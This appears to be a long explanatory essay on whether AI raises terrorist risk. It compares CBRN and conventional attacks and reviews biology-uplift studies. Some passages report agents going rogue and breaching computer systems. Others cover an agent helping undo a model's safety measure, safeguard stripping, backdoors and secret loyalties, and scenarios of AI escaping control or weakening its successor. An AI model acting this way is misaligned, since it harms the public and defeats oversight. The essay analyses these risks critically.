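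Specialists have been too complacent before. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, quote the terrorism scholar Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many other analysts dismissed early worries about drones. They imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, which American aircraft would easily shoot down. Islamic State adapted small drones instead. This fits the theory that terrorists adopt what is cheap and available, but analysts who knew the theory still failed to foresee which cheap tool would matter.

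### The record of chemical and biological attacks

In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the American journalist Peter Bergen (2026) describes how fear of such weapons took hold in Washington after 9/11, and how little terrorists achieved with them before and since. The table compares some of his cases with attacks that used ordinary weapons.

| Attacker | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
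| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo, 1995 | Tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, recruited scientists | 13 deaths from nerve gas |
| Bruce Ivins, United States, 2001 | A leading government researcher with access to secure laboratories | 5 deaths from anthrax letters |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–2007 | An insurgent network in a country at war | A series of crude chemical bombs that killed by their blast |
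| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | About 30,000 fighters, and control of more people than live in New York City | Dozens of crude chemical attacks, but no effective weapons programme |
| Omar Mateen, Orlando, 2016 | Semi-automatic weapons, no training from a terrorist group | 49 deaths |
| Islamic State supporter, Manhattan, 2017 | A vehicle | 8 deaths |
| Islamic State supporter, New Orleans, 2025 | A truck | 14 deaths |

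Counts of the dead in Tokyo differ (Breaking Defense gives 19), but on any of them, a wealthy organisation with trained chemists killed fewer people in a crowded underground railway than one untrained man, Mateen, killed in a nightclub. Mateen also killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters. That comparison is less informative because Ivins posted his letters to journalists and members of Congress, so the low toll may reflect his aims as well as his abilities.

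Bergen also describes three plots in which Islamist militants tried to make a poison, in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. None of the militants got as far as using it.

Al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that after 9/11 American forces found writings on chemical and biological warfare, laboratories and videotaped experiments in the group's compounds in Afghanistan. They also learned of its contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists. Osama bin Laden told a journalist that he already had chemical and nuclear weapons, which was almost certainly a bluff. Al-Qaeda had a safe haven for a time, but it never carried out a serious attack with such weapons. Its case is therefore better evidence that they are hard to make than that terrorists don't want them.

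*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counted 565 events between 1990 and 2020 in which non-state actors used, planned to use or threatened to use CBRN weapons. These events killed 980 people. Biological agents caused 19 of the deaths, and radiological and nuclear agents caused none. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), terrorism of all kinds killed 5,582 people in 2025, a fairly quiet year. That is more than five times as many people as CBRN terrorism killed in 31 years.

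Death counts somewhat understate the harm. The Tokyo attack injured about 5,500 people, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a medical paper on preparing for mass casualties. The same paper reports that CBRN weapons were used in 0.2% of terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019.

### Why Bergen expects AI to change the record

Bergen thinks terrorists failed in the past because the barriers were so high, and he expects AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of new organisms) to lower them.

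He points out that terrorists are often well placed to use new technology. In 2006 he and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets, including 9/11 and the London bombings of 2005. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and most of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering.

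The technology is also moving quickly. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses attack bacteria and do not cause disease. Bergen worries that others could use the same ability to cause harm, though he notes that the work is still highly complex and needs specialised laboratories.

The danger also feels to him more like reality than "politicized hype" because the warnings come from the heads of AI companies. The claims about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from politicians, and they were wrong. He ends by citing the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote after studying Pearl Harbor that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

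These reasons vary in strength. The study of educated jihadists can support either side, since these men had technical training and still chose bombs and hijacked aircraft. Aum Shinrikyo also had scientists. Company leaders have commercial interests.

Bergen's main point still holds despite these objections. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State could not consult the kind of patient adviser that Amodei fears. Their record is a poor guide to the future if they lacked that kind of help, but a much better one if they lacked practical skill, reliable equipment or a safe place to work.

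### The case for attention to ordinary attacks

Other specialists accept that AI makes terrorists more dangerous but think companies are guarding against the wrong attacks. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes this case in Breaking Defense. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and poor technical skill and bad logistics are major reasons why their attacks fail. Better information can help with both. AI companies have spent the past year hiring CBRN specialists and funding work on CBRN threats, but Brobst sees few similar efforts against conventional ones.

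To show what is at stake, he compares attacks of similar kinds that had very different results:

- The bombing of the Boston Marathon killed 5 people, by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168.
- The San Bernardino shooting killed 14 people, and the Islamic State attacks in Paris killed 130.

Brobst attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. If AI raised the death toll of even a few attacks a year from the lower figure to the higher one, hundreds more people would die.

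The comparison probably overstates what AI could do. The Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training as well as manuals. An organisation carried out the Paris attacks, and a chatbot can't supply accomplices who are willing to die. Brobst is more convincing when he says that easier access to public information can matter, since not everyone with access to it can find what they need and use it.

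He wants companies to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, and to weigh how likely a threat is as well as how bad it could be. He also wants them to work with police and intelligence agencies to find suspicious accounts, and to strengthen safeguards on questions about conventional weapons.

Help with planning an ordinary attack may be harder to block than help with a dangerous virus. Few people have an innocent need for detailed help with such a virus, so a company can block most of these requests without refusing many legitimate users. Planning an attack involves maps, translation, timetables and shopping, which millions of people ask about every day. A filter strict enough to stop an attacker at that stage would also block many harmless requests, including those from tourists. This gives companies a practical reason to concentrate on CBRN weapons, even if ordinary attacks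 are more likely.

### Hadley's answer to the sceptics

Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services and has tested how AI models answer requests from would-be terrorists. In July 2026 he wrote that he agreed with nearly all of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's reasoning, but that it led to a conclusion they had not intended.

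The three had argued that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple, available and easy to adapt. Hadley replies that this describes an open-weight model with its safeguards removed well. Such a model runs on private hardware, without an account or a company monitoring its use. He thinks it comes close to an ideal tool for terrorists by the sceptics' own criteria. The preference for ordinary technology is reassuring only while dangerous technology is expensive and rare.

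Glazzard and his colleagues could answer that an available tool is not necessarily useful. They argue that a terrorist adopts a tool because it solves a problem he has, and a man with a rifle and a target may have no problem that a language model can solve. The best models are also not quite cheap and simple. Hadley concedes that an individual cannot run the largest open-weight models at home, but he points out that a company in a permissive country could host a copy without safeguards for anyone with an account.

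However, terrorists may not need the largest models. Broekaert and Clarke note that the models people can run on their own machines are often much weaker than the leading commercial ones, but good enough for many terrorist tasks. This strengthens Hadley's argument about ordinary attacks more than his argument about the most difficult weapons, where a weaker model would be a greater handicap.

Like Amodei, Hadley worries more about extended help than about any single secret, but he is thinking mainly of individuals who radicalise themselves online. Over a long conversation, a model might correct such a person's mistakes, settle his doubts and treat his plans as serious, without telling him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. Broekaert and Clarke likewise think that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects. Glazzard and his colleagues judge AI by whether it brings a sudden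 transformation, so they may pay too little attention to harm that accumulates slowly.

Hadley wants developers of open-weight models to try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release and to publish the results. He does not want to ban these models, which he considers among the most valuable developments in the field.

### Do rare catastrophes outweigh common attacks?

Glazzard and his colleagues write that any money or time governments spend on AI-enabled terrorism is unavailable for other counter-terrorism work, or for defending against cyberattacks by hostile states and criminal gangs, which they consider potentially far more serious. Hadley makes the same argument about research funding. He says most charitable money for AI safety comes from a few funders who care mainly about catastrophes, while terrorists and criminals already use AI for radicalisation, fraud and the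 sexual exploitation of children.

Overreaction can also do direct harm. The fear that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. Bergen estimates that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, about 200 times as many people as all CBRN terrorism killed in three decades. The war also helped to create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which went on to use crude chemical weapons. Chatbot filters are far milder than an invasion, so this is more a reason to be careful about the response than a reason to ignore the threat.

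The usual reply is that a rare event can do more harm than all the common ones put together. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempts and the chance of success, but they call a rise in severity only "a realistic possibility", because physical obstacles remain. Brobst's argument is mostly about the chance of success. The argument about pandemics depends on severity, which could be great enough to outweigh a tiny chance of success.

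Terrorism has a long tail of very deadly attacks, so planning only for typical ones would leave people badly unprepared. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* covers 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. They killed an average of 4.35 people each, but the largest killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested whether 9/11 was a freak event. They removed it from a record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and fitted statistical curves to the largest of the rest. They estimated an 11–35% chance that a record like this would include at least one attack as deadly as 9/11.

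This pattern does not show that the rarest attacks do the most harm, however. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the sizes fit a curve called a power law, with an exponent of about 2.4. That has two consequences:

- An attack at least ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare, because 10^1.4 ≈ 25.
- Each tenfold step up in size therefore contributes about 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 times as many deaths as the step below.

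Attacks that kill 100 to 1,000 people would thus cause about 40% as many deaths in total as attacks that kill 10 to 100. All attacks that kill more than 100 people would together cause about two-thirds as many deaths as those that kill 10 to 100. If future terrorism followed the old pattern, most deaths would come from ordinary attacks, as the people who want more attention to these attacks believe.

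The case for putting catastrophe first therefore depends on a weapon that doesn't follow this pattern, and a contagious disease might be one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and also helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, he thinks, the chance would rise to 1% a year and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages over many possible years, almost all of which would have no such epidemic.

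The increase of 12,000 is more than twice the number of people terrorists of all kinds killed in 2025. To do as much harm through ordinary attacks, AI would have to more than triple deaths from terrorism. The subject experts and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work estimated a smaller increase, from 2,000 to 8,000, but AI would still have to double deaths from terrorism to match it.

The historical record can neither refute nor support these estimates, which rest heavily on judgement. If the yearly chance is 0.15%, there is a 96% chance of getting through 30 years without such an epidemic, and even at 1% the chance is 74%. Righetti's range for the scenario with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Mauroni cites the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who complained in 2005 that studies of bioterrorism relied on spurious statistics and greatly exaggerated the consequences.

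The best use of the next hour or dollar depends on how much harm it would prevent, so even a correct estimate of the total harm would not settle it. Suppose that AI raises deaths from ordinary terrorism by 10%, or about 560 a year. A new safeguard that prevented a fifth of those extra deaths would save about 110 lives a year. Another safeguard that prevented 5% of the extra deaths AI causes through epidemics would save more lives only if those deaths averaged more than about 2,200 a year.

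- If AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics, the second safeguard saves 600 lives a year.
- If AI adds 1,200, it saves 60.

The better choice changes if the estimate falls to a tenth of Righetti's, and his estimates are uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The opportunity-cost argument is therefore a weak reason to ignore biological weapons, and Byman and Subrahmanian, despite their doubts, agree that small chances of catastrophe "justify sustained vigilance". The argument is a much stronger reason not to spend nearly everything on preventing biological attacks, particularly since almost nobody has tried the cheaper measures against ordinary ones.

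The two kinds of work also overlap. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise companies for fixating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglecting terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons and explosives. They argue that a test for one of these threats is a poor substitute for a test for another, because the technical work is so different. But they add that someone who asks AI for help with explosives may be practising for a later biological attack. A company that monitors only for catastrophic threats could miss these early signs.

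## The case that skilled people, developers or states are the larger danger

Hersman and Nelson criticize the fixation on a lone terrorist with a virus, but they still think users are dangerous. Some other critics fear trained scientists more than untrained users. Others most fear the companies and governments that own the strongest models, or the models themselves.

### Trained people gain first

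In 2026 some people who work on biosecurity argued that how much AI helps novices is the wrong thing to measure. When a model gets better at biology, a working scientist benefits before a beginner does, because the scientist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Someone with partial training may lack only a single technique or piece of knowledge, which a model can often supply. By the time a complete beginner can finish difficult laboratory work with a model's help, models will have been helping people with some training for much longer. A company that tightens its safeguards only once beginners succeed may therefore be years late.

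These critics also point out that the best-known attackers, such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the researcher blamed for the anthrax letters, were not beginners. But Bergen notes that Aum's scientists still failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction. Their example supports the critics only if the scientists failed because they lacked knowledge that a model could supply.

The usual objection is that there are far more untrained people than experts. Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the source of the epidemic estimates above, separates the number of people with the intent and resources to attack from their chance of success. Some invented numbers show how these two factors can affect the risk in opposite directions. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could, regardless of training, and each such person tries once.

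| Group | Willing people | Chance of success without AI | Expected successes without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million untrained people | 300 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
| 5 million people with some training | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
| 200,000 people with biology doctorates | 0.2 | 1 in 20 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |

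Without AI, people with doctorates are the largest danger, although there is only a one in five chance that any of them is willing. With AI, people with some training become the largest danger. Untrained people become ten times more likely to succeed but still account for the fewest expected successes. If a later model gave them a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, however, they would account for 0.3 expected successes, more than four times as many as the other two groups in the table combined.

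So the critics could be right about today's models even if Amodei is right about later ones. Amodei's estimate for January 2026 was about people with a science or engineering degree outside biology, who belong near the middle row. The table also assumes that people in every group are equally likely to be willing to kill. If Amodei is right that trained people are less likely to want to, the numbers in the bottom row would be smaller.

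Experts are harder to study than novices, which partly explains why researchers have concentrated on novices. A researcher with three years in the laboratory and a professor with twenty are both experts, and a small trial could easily put most of the professors in one group. The critics suggest having each expert do one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with AI as well. Half the participants would start with AI so that practice didn't favour either condition. The design is sensible, but it depends on finding two equally hard tasks. It also measures how much AI speeds up ordinary work, which may differ from how much it helps with the step where an attacker would otherwise fail.

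### Coding agents help both groups

Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risk in two. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by explaining existing biology to novices, while specialised biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) argues that this division is breaking down. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over many steps, can operate the specialised models for people who don't know how. They also let experts try out far more designs.

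To test part of this, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a commercial coding agent to partly undo a safety measure in a published biological model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. The agent never refused a request or asked what the work was for. Black, an expert, had earlier needed several weeks for a similar job.

Righetti and colleagues think the altered model adds little risk, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks. Its improvement on data it had not trained on was small enough to be due to chance. Lukosiute could also use published code that did not exist when Black did his work. She knows a great deal about AI, so she is more representative of people who have half of the necessary skills than of untrained users. The experiment suggests that an agent may supply some of the skills they lack.

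But coding may not be the main obstacle. The three estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 now. Its training data took decades to produce and cost about $12 billion. If a dangerous new design needs new data on that scale, a coding agent won't help an individual much, and the danger lies mostly with governments and large institutions that can pay for the experiments. The researchers suspect that data is a strong bottleneck but are uncertain, because some narrow, harmful abilities might need little of it.

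### The power of those who own the models

An AI company has fuller access to its models than its customers do, including to versions without safeguards, and it has far more computing power. Amodei, who runs an AI company, ranks the seizure of power above attacks by individuals and includes AI companies among those who might attempt it. These companies own large data centres and know best how to use the models, and some of them reach many millions of people every day.

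Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, examined the danger from governments in a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He notes that a government that wants to persecute its opponents normally needs many people to cooperate. Tax inspectors and police officers can leak documents, refuse orders or resign. AI systems that replaced them would do none of this. The laws that limit government power were also not designed for AI, which can identify anonymous people and make important decisions about millions of citizens automatically. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

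Barak therefore worries about some proposed measures against dangerous users. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted organisations would make misuse harder, but it would also give them a large advantage over everyone else. He accepts restrictions that target "specific measurable risks" and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical risks. His employer sells access to AI, so his view suits its business. The argument is still serious, because whoever decides which users are trustworthy gains power.

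He writes that if intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have far more computing power than bad ones, defenders may win in many settings where attackers win today. They could predict an attacker's moves and use strategies the attacker has never thought of. This is a good reason to worry less about lone attackers. But the same reasoning implies that if the company or government with the most computing power were the bad actor, everyone else would have little chance of stopping it.

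Some developers hope to prevent a power grab by training models to refuse to take part in one. Barak thinks relying on this will fail. He argues that a model inside a classified system has too little information about the outside world to determine whether its task is part of something sinister, and that military users will want a system that follows clear rules. He would rather give strong models to courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens so that they can keep watch on the government.

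Someone who fears users more can reply that a company is much easier to restrain than a stranger with a grudge. Its location is known, its staff may report misconduct, and it depends on chips and electricity that a government can cut off. But this argument requires an independent institution strong enough to restrain the company. It fails when the government is the one abusing the models, or when the company has become more powerful than its regulator.

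### What states might do to each other

States can also cause a disaster without intending to oppress anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the fear that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could appear very quickly and give one country a decisive advantage. Some analysts think such a system could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so good that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. Submarines, which helped keep the Cold War fairly stable, would then no longer have that effect.

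James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough too soon for the advantage to last. But as the paper points out, a government that fears a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, for instance by striking the other side's data centres, even if its fear is unjustified. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so such an attack could kill far more people than any terrorist has. This could happen without anyone acting maliciously, and checks on customers would not prevent it.

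### Insiders, thieves and unreleased models

An individual who works for a developer, or steals from one, can also gain more power than a customer has. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes two ways of corrupting a model: backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular signal, and secret loyalties, which make the model covertly serve somebody's interests. An employee with access to training would be well placed to create either. Millions of innocent people might then use a model that works for someone else, and a company that checked only its customers would find nothing wrong. The paper rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attempt such an attack, but less likely than a state to succeed.

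The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lists the accidental leak of a model and its theft by malicious actors among the dangers that come from careless developers. A thief can run a stolen model without filters or monitoring. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, but the stolen one may be more capable than anything the company has released. Terrorists probably could not steal such a model themselves in the near future, but they might later get a copy if a government stole one.

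The public may never see the strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

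Outsiders can't check these accounts or Amodei's figures on uplift. But employees who say their company's best product is too dangerous to sell are arguing against the company's financial interest, at least in the short run, so simple self-interest is a less likely explanation.

Barak objects to keeping such a model internal as a precaution against dangerous users, because the work left for it, such as national security and training the next model, would be the riskiest work of all. If a model is reliable enough for that, he thinks its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. He adds that failures can go unnoticed in closed environments, whereas millions of outside users and independent researchers would find many of them.

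This reply goes a little too far. A company can know each of the few hundred people who use an internal model, but it can't know a billion customers, some of whom will spend all day trying to get past the safeguards. Barak concedes that the two settings are open to different attacks. Holding a model back reduces misuse by customers, but it leaves the dangers from staff, owners and the model itself, and may make them worse.

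### The system itself

People who fear loss of control think the debate about bad customers misses the main problem, which is that a highly capable AI system might pursue goals that nobody gave it, hide this during testing and resist correction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a system that escapes and creates a virus so that desperate people will give it more computing power in the hope of a cure. The weapon is the same as in Amodei's scenario, but there is no malicious user to ban. In another scenario, *AI 2027*, each generation of models helps build the next until one deliberately makes its successor less trustworthy. On this view, money and attention spent on screening customers would be better spent on making the systems controllable, or on ensuring they aren't built.

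Barak finds the second story more realistic than the first but thinks both have become less likely. He writes that current models cheat, disobey and make things up, but that their failures usually relate to the task. A model may follow an instruction too literally, or pursue it so eagerly that it ignores common sense. It rarely pretends to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. If so, developers can use one model to watch another without much fear that the two will conspire. He admits that this could change as models improve, and that even the milder failures could do great harm in important work.

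Events since July have made the danger less hypothetical. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went rogue during the year and broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and governments in the United States and Australia. The breaches show that AI systems can cause serious security failures when no customer is trying to attack anyone. They don't on their own show that the agents had secret goals, because an agent that breaks into a computer because it is too eager to finish its task would still fit Barak's description.

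People who mainly fear that a superintelligent system will disobey its creators want more research on aligning such systems with their creators' goals, but people who fear what the creators might order it to do have a reason to want less. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*, that he would like to halt this research.

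### Is "users rather than developers" a real choice?

Casper also co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, with Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others. It appeared on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The paper studies the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that may help the terrorist, from a model's development to its release and use.

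An AI-assisted attack requires both a person who wants to carry it out and a model that helps. Suppose that 100 people a year ask a model for help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 99 of them. If the company weakens the safeguards so that they stop only 98, two people get help instead of one, the same result as if twice as many people had asked under the original safeguards. It makes little sense to ask whether the users or the company are at fault for the second person getting help. But the company could have prevented it, and changing a company's decision is much easier than changing the minds of everyone who might ask.

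Developers have made such decisions badly. Juelich writes that on 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. Nobody carried out these plans, so the finding shows what the models will provide but not whether a terrorist could act on it. Developers of biological models often don't test for such problems. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before these models are released, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of releases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, quotes one who holds these developers primarily responsible for the risk because they have a unique ability to reduce it.

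A model can reach people through firms that did not build it. Some of these distributors host models that anyone can download, and others run them for paying customers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that users can bypass the safeguards of open-weight models and that existing rules are not equipped for this. Even a developer that tests such a model carefully before publishing it depends on everyone who passes the model on to keep the safeguards in place.

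Governments set the rules for all of these companies, and their wars can also make terrorism worse. Kempkey and colleagues judge that more conflict among countries other than the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI capabilities are likely to spread from one group to another. They stress that the effect could be much larger or smaller than they think, especially for biological attacks.

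The pre-mortem ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions, meaning predictions that events could prove wrong. They concern how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may happen. Casper told Pazzanese that he and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use similar thresholds. He described two things that he thinks people can already predict:

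- The harm will probably come from biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already worry about most.
- The attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one, which people can use only through the company that runs it.

Researchers rarely say in advance what they expect, and it is useful when they do. But the second prediction may be hard to prove wrong. Only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would count against it, and after any successful attack people will be tempted to call the safeguards poor, so someone would need to define good safeguards beforehand. The threshold also includes attacks far smaller than the epidemics that worry Amodei, so we might learn little about the worst attacks from a first attack that fits the predictions.

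Whether users or developers are the larger danger affects who a company should allow to use a very capable model. People who fear customers want it to admit fewer of them, while people who fear the owners want many independent people to have access. Strong safeguards and close monitoring can ease this conflict by letting the company serve more people at the same level of risk, but they don't remove it, because monitoring also gives the company more knowledge about its customers and more power over them.

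One danger can also lead to another. Barak thinks that if AI goes very badly, the most likely cause is a combination of failures. In one scenario he sketches, job losses turn the public against AI. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and withdraws new models from the public. Developers now use their strongest models only internally and for national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

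In Barak's scenario, the terrorists kill relatively few people, and most of the harm comes from how governments respond. He offers it as a rough outline, not a forecast, and each step could easily fail. The governments' first reaction is plausible enough, though. Brobst warned in Breaking Defense that a major attack could bring compulsory data collection, surveillance and limits on distributing models.

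## Does AI make untrained people more capable?

Those who fear dangerous users assume that AI can give untrained people abilities they would otherwise lack. Researchers have tested this mainly in biology, by comparing novices who have AI and the internet with novices who have only the internet. Novices with AI answer difficult questions far better, and in some studies they write better plans. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI finished the work no more often than those without it.

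In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published early studies in which people worked on hypothetical biological threats on paper. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Both used models from 2023, which were much weaker at biology than later ones.

### Tests on a screen

The clearest gains come from computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Those with AI access could consult several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers.

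Novices with AI answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without it, or roughly three and a half times as many. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even with AI, novices got more than four in five answers wrong. Many of the questions were hard to get fully right because they asked for every correct statement in a list.

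On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, 33% to 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues.

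These results come from few people. Ten people without a scientific background took all the tests that needed no programming, alternating between AI and no AI over two months. Alternating cancels out differences in ability, but even thousands of answers from ten people would be weak evidence about everybody else. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Most of them did only one, so those comparisons involve few people with AI and few without it.

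On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices using models. In molecular biology it scored 49%, about twice the score of novices with AI. Novices' involvement lowered the score. About 83% of them tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes reject the good one, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have raised the novices' score.

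A high score on a test taken with an AI model's help doesn't necessarily mean the person has become more capable, because they can copy the model's answers without understanding them.

AI gave no advantage in one long virology exercise, where people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. All participants were given the central paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which AI does well. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the exercise is poor evidence either way.

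### Written plans

Writing a plan is harder than answering a question because the writer has to work out what to ask. The UK's AI Security Institute had non-experts write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had as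 few as 8 to 10 participants.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of written plans, found much less uplift. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to test a model before its release. Biology participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Each person played a fictional attacker with limited money and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

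Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count "material uplift" only if AI raised a score by at least a tenth of its scale and by more than chance could explain. AI had to do this both for people who wrote their plan with it from the start and for people who used it to improve a plan they had already written. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and no field met the threshold in a second round of tests.

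In chemistry, good teaching from the model did not lead to meaningfully better plans. Specialists rated its teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical cases, compared with 19% in biology.

These findings are less contradictory than they look, partly because the trials set different tasks. AISI asked for one technical procedure, while Amazon asked for a plan for a whole attack, including many steps where knowledge of biology doesn't help. The trials also used different models. Amazon's rule would miss a real improvement that was small or that appeared only when people started from scratch. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the size of the effect may also depend on users' prior knowledge. A model can therefore help greatly with one part of a plan without making much difference to the whole.

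The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial that compared novices using the company's new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Because both groups used AI, the trial does not measure how much AI helps novices compared with having only the internet.

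Nobody carried out any of these plans. The scores are specialists' guesses about what would have happened, and a laboratory is a better test.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

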